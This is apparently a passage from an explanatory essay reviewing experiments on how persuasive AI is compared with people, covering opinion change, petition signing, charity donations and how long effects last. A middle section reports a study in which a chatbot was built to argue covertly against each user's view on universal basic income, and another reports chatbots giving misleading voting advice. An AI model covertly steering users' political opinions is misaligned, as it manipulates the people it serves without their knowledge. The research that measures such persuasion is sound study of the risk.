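Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants into 49 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, politics and personality. AI had a statistically clear lead over human persuaders in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. If persuasion depends mainly on the audience, some groups should resist AI as successfully as they resist people, but only four groups showed no such lead.

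AI's lead varied most with what people already thought. It was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low, at the 25th percentile, and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. This is partly because people who start near the top of the scale can't move much higher. AI's lead was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

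AI was especially good at winning over opponents. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. About half the opponents still didn't support the position, so the audience does limit persuasion, but that limit was well above what the best human persuaders had reached. All these people had agreed to take part in paid studies, and for most of them the policies probably weren't tied to their identity or income.

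### From opinions to actions

People don't always act on a change of opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

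The tactics that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second study, focusing on information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the tactics. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but it got signatures mainly from people who did. The logarithmic relation between claims and opinions may therefore be of little use for predicting how far AI could go in getting people to act.

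Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give, and those who gave donated much more.

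The experiments bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which *AI is not normal technology* describes as falsified or soon to be. AI did outperform trained people by a wide margin, at least with donations. But the prediction covers only acts against a person's self-interest, and Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, don't regard a small gift to charity as a good test of that. When someone signs a petition they already support, it requires almost no sacrifice and may be in their interest.

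The prediction has therefore not been falsified, but the reasoning behind it is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to be near the limit of persuasiveness already, and in text conversations they were not. To defend the prediction now, they would need a reason why persuading people to act against their self-interest is different. One plausible reason is that people look harder for a trick when they have more to lose.

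### The effect months later

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 conversation study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation.

| | Immediately | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |
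| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Only the AI's effect, not the humans', was large enough to distinguish from zero. If the change in opinion had kept shrinking by 60% every month, almost none of it would have been left after ten months, so the fading seems to slow down. The effect on donations didn't last. When the researchers gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

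The size of AI's advantage is harder to describe at follow-up, because AI's remaining effect is nearly five times the human one but only 1.5 points larger on a 100-point scale. A campaign speaking to voters the day before an election would care about the first column of the table, while a movement trying to change a country's opinions would care about the second.

### Ordinary use and the 2026 elections

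In these contests, people were paid to have a political conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, one group's assistant began to argue quietly against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was meant to raise the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation.

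After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). This was about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, the same as the average effect that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for presidential campaign advertisements. Another group then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, open persuasion changed the share in favour by 21 percentage points and stealth persuasion by 1.

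The difference arose partly because the assistant rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it, and four in ten users never saw a mention. But rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users noticed them too, rating the assistant as slightly more biased and being less willing to recommend it.

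Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained the assistant, so a company willing to annoy its users might have a larger effect. Their result still suggests that the number of people who will listen matters more than how persuasive the AI is. If one voter in 200 had an open conversation that moved support by 21 points, average support among all voters would change by only about 0.1 points.

The experiment ran shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day and sometimes try to change voters' minds. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting industry expected AI to revolutionise campaigns, while others thought text messages were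 a limited and annoying tool that AI wouldn't improve. Settling this would require comparing how people voted with and without the messages, as in the field experiments on earlier campaigns.

Voters also asked chatbots for advice. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. Such requests seem to be a tiny share of AI use. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. But people have so many conversations with AI that even a tiny share could matter in a close race.

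### Untested kinds of persuasion

None of these experiments tried to persuade people to seriously harm their own interests, such as by handing over their savings or a company's passwords. Researchers have ethical reasons not to attempt this, but criminals already do it, so fraud records may eventually provide better evidence than experiments. The studies also measured opinions, signatures and small donations, not how people vote after talking to an AI persuader.

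The contests with human experts all took place in writing, between strangers. In person, a canvasser can respond to a frown, and a doctor or an old friend starts with trust that a chatbot would have to earn. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which messages between friends were unusually effective at getting people to vote. They also cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so speech may help human persuaders less than one might expect. A machine could also use speech, and could build a relationship over years. Users spent twelve weeks with the researchers' assistant, eight of them with stealth persuasion, which is a poor guide to how persuasive a machine could be after years of contact.

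The audiences also had no AI of their own to consult. An AI adviser could check each claim as the persuader made it and point out what the persuader had left out, which would probably weaken the tactic of making more claims than anyone can check. None of the experiments had two AI persuaders argue opposite sides of an issue to the same audience. Their arguments might largely cancel out, or the side with the better evidence might gain. The result might also depend on which side could afford the better model.
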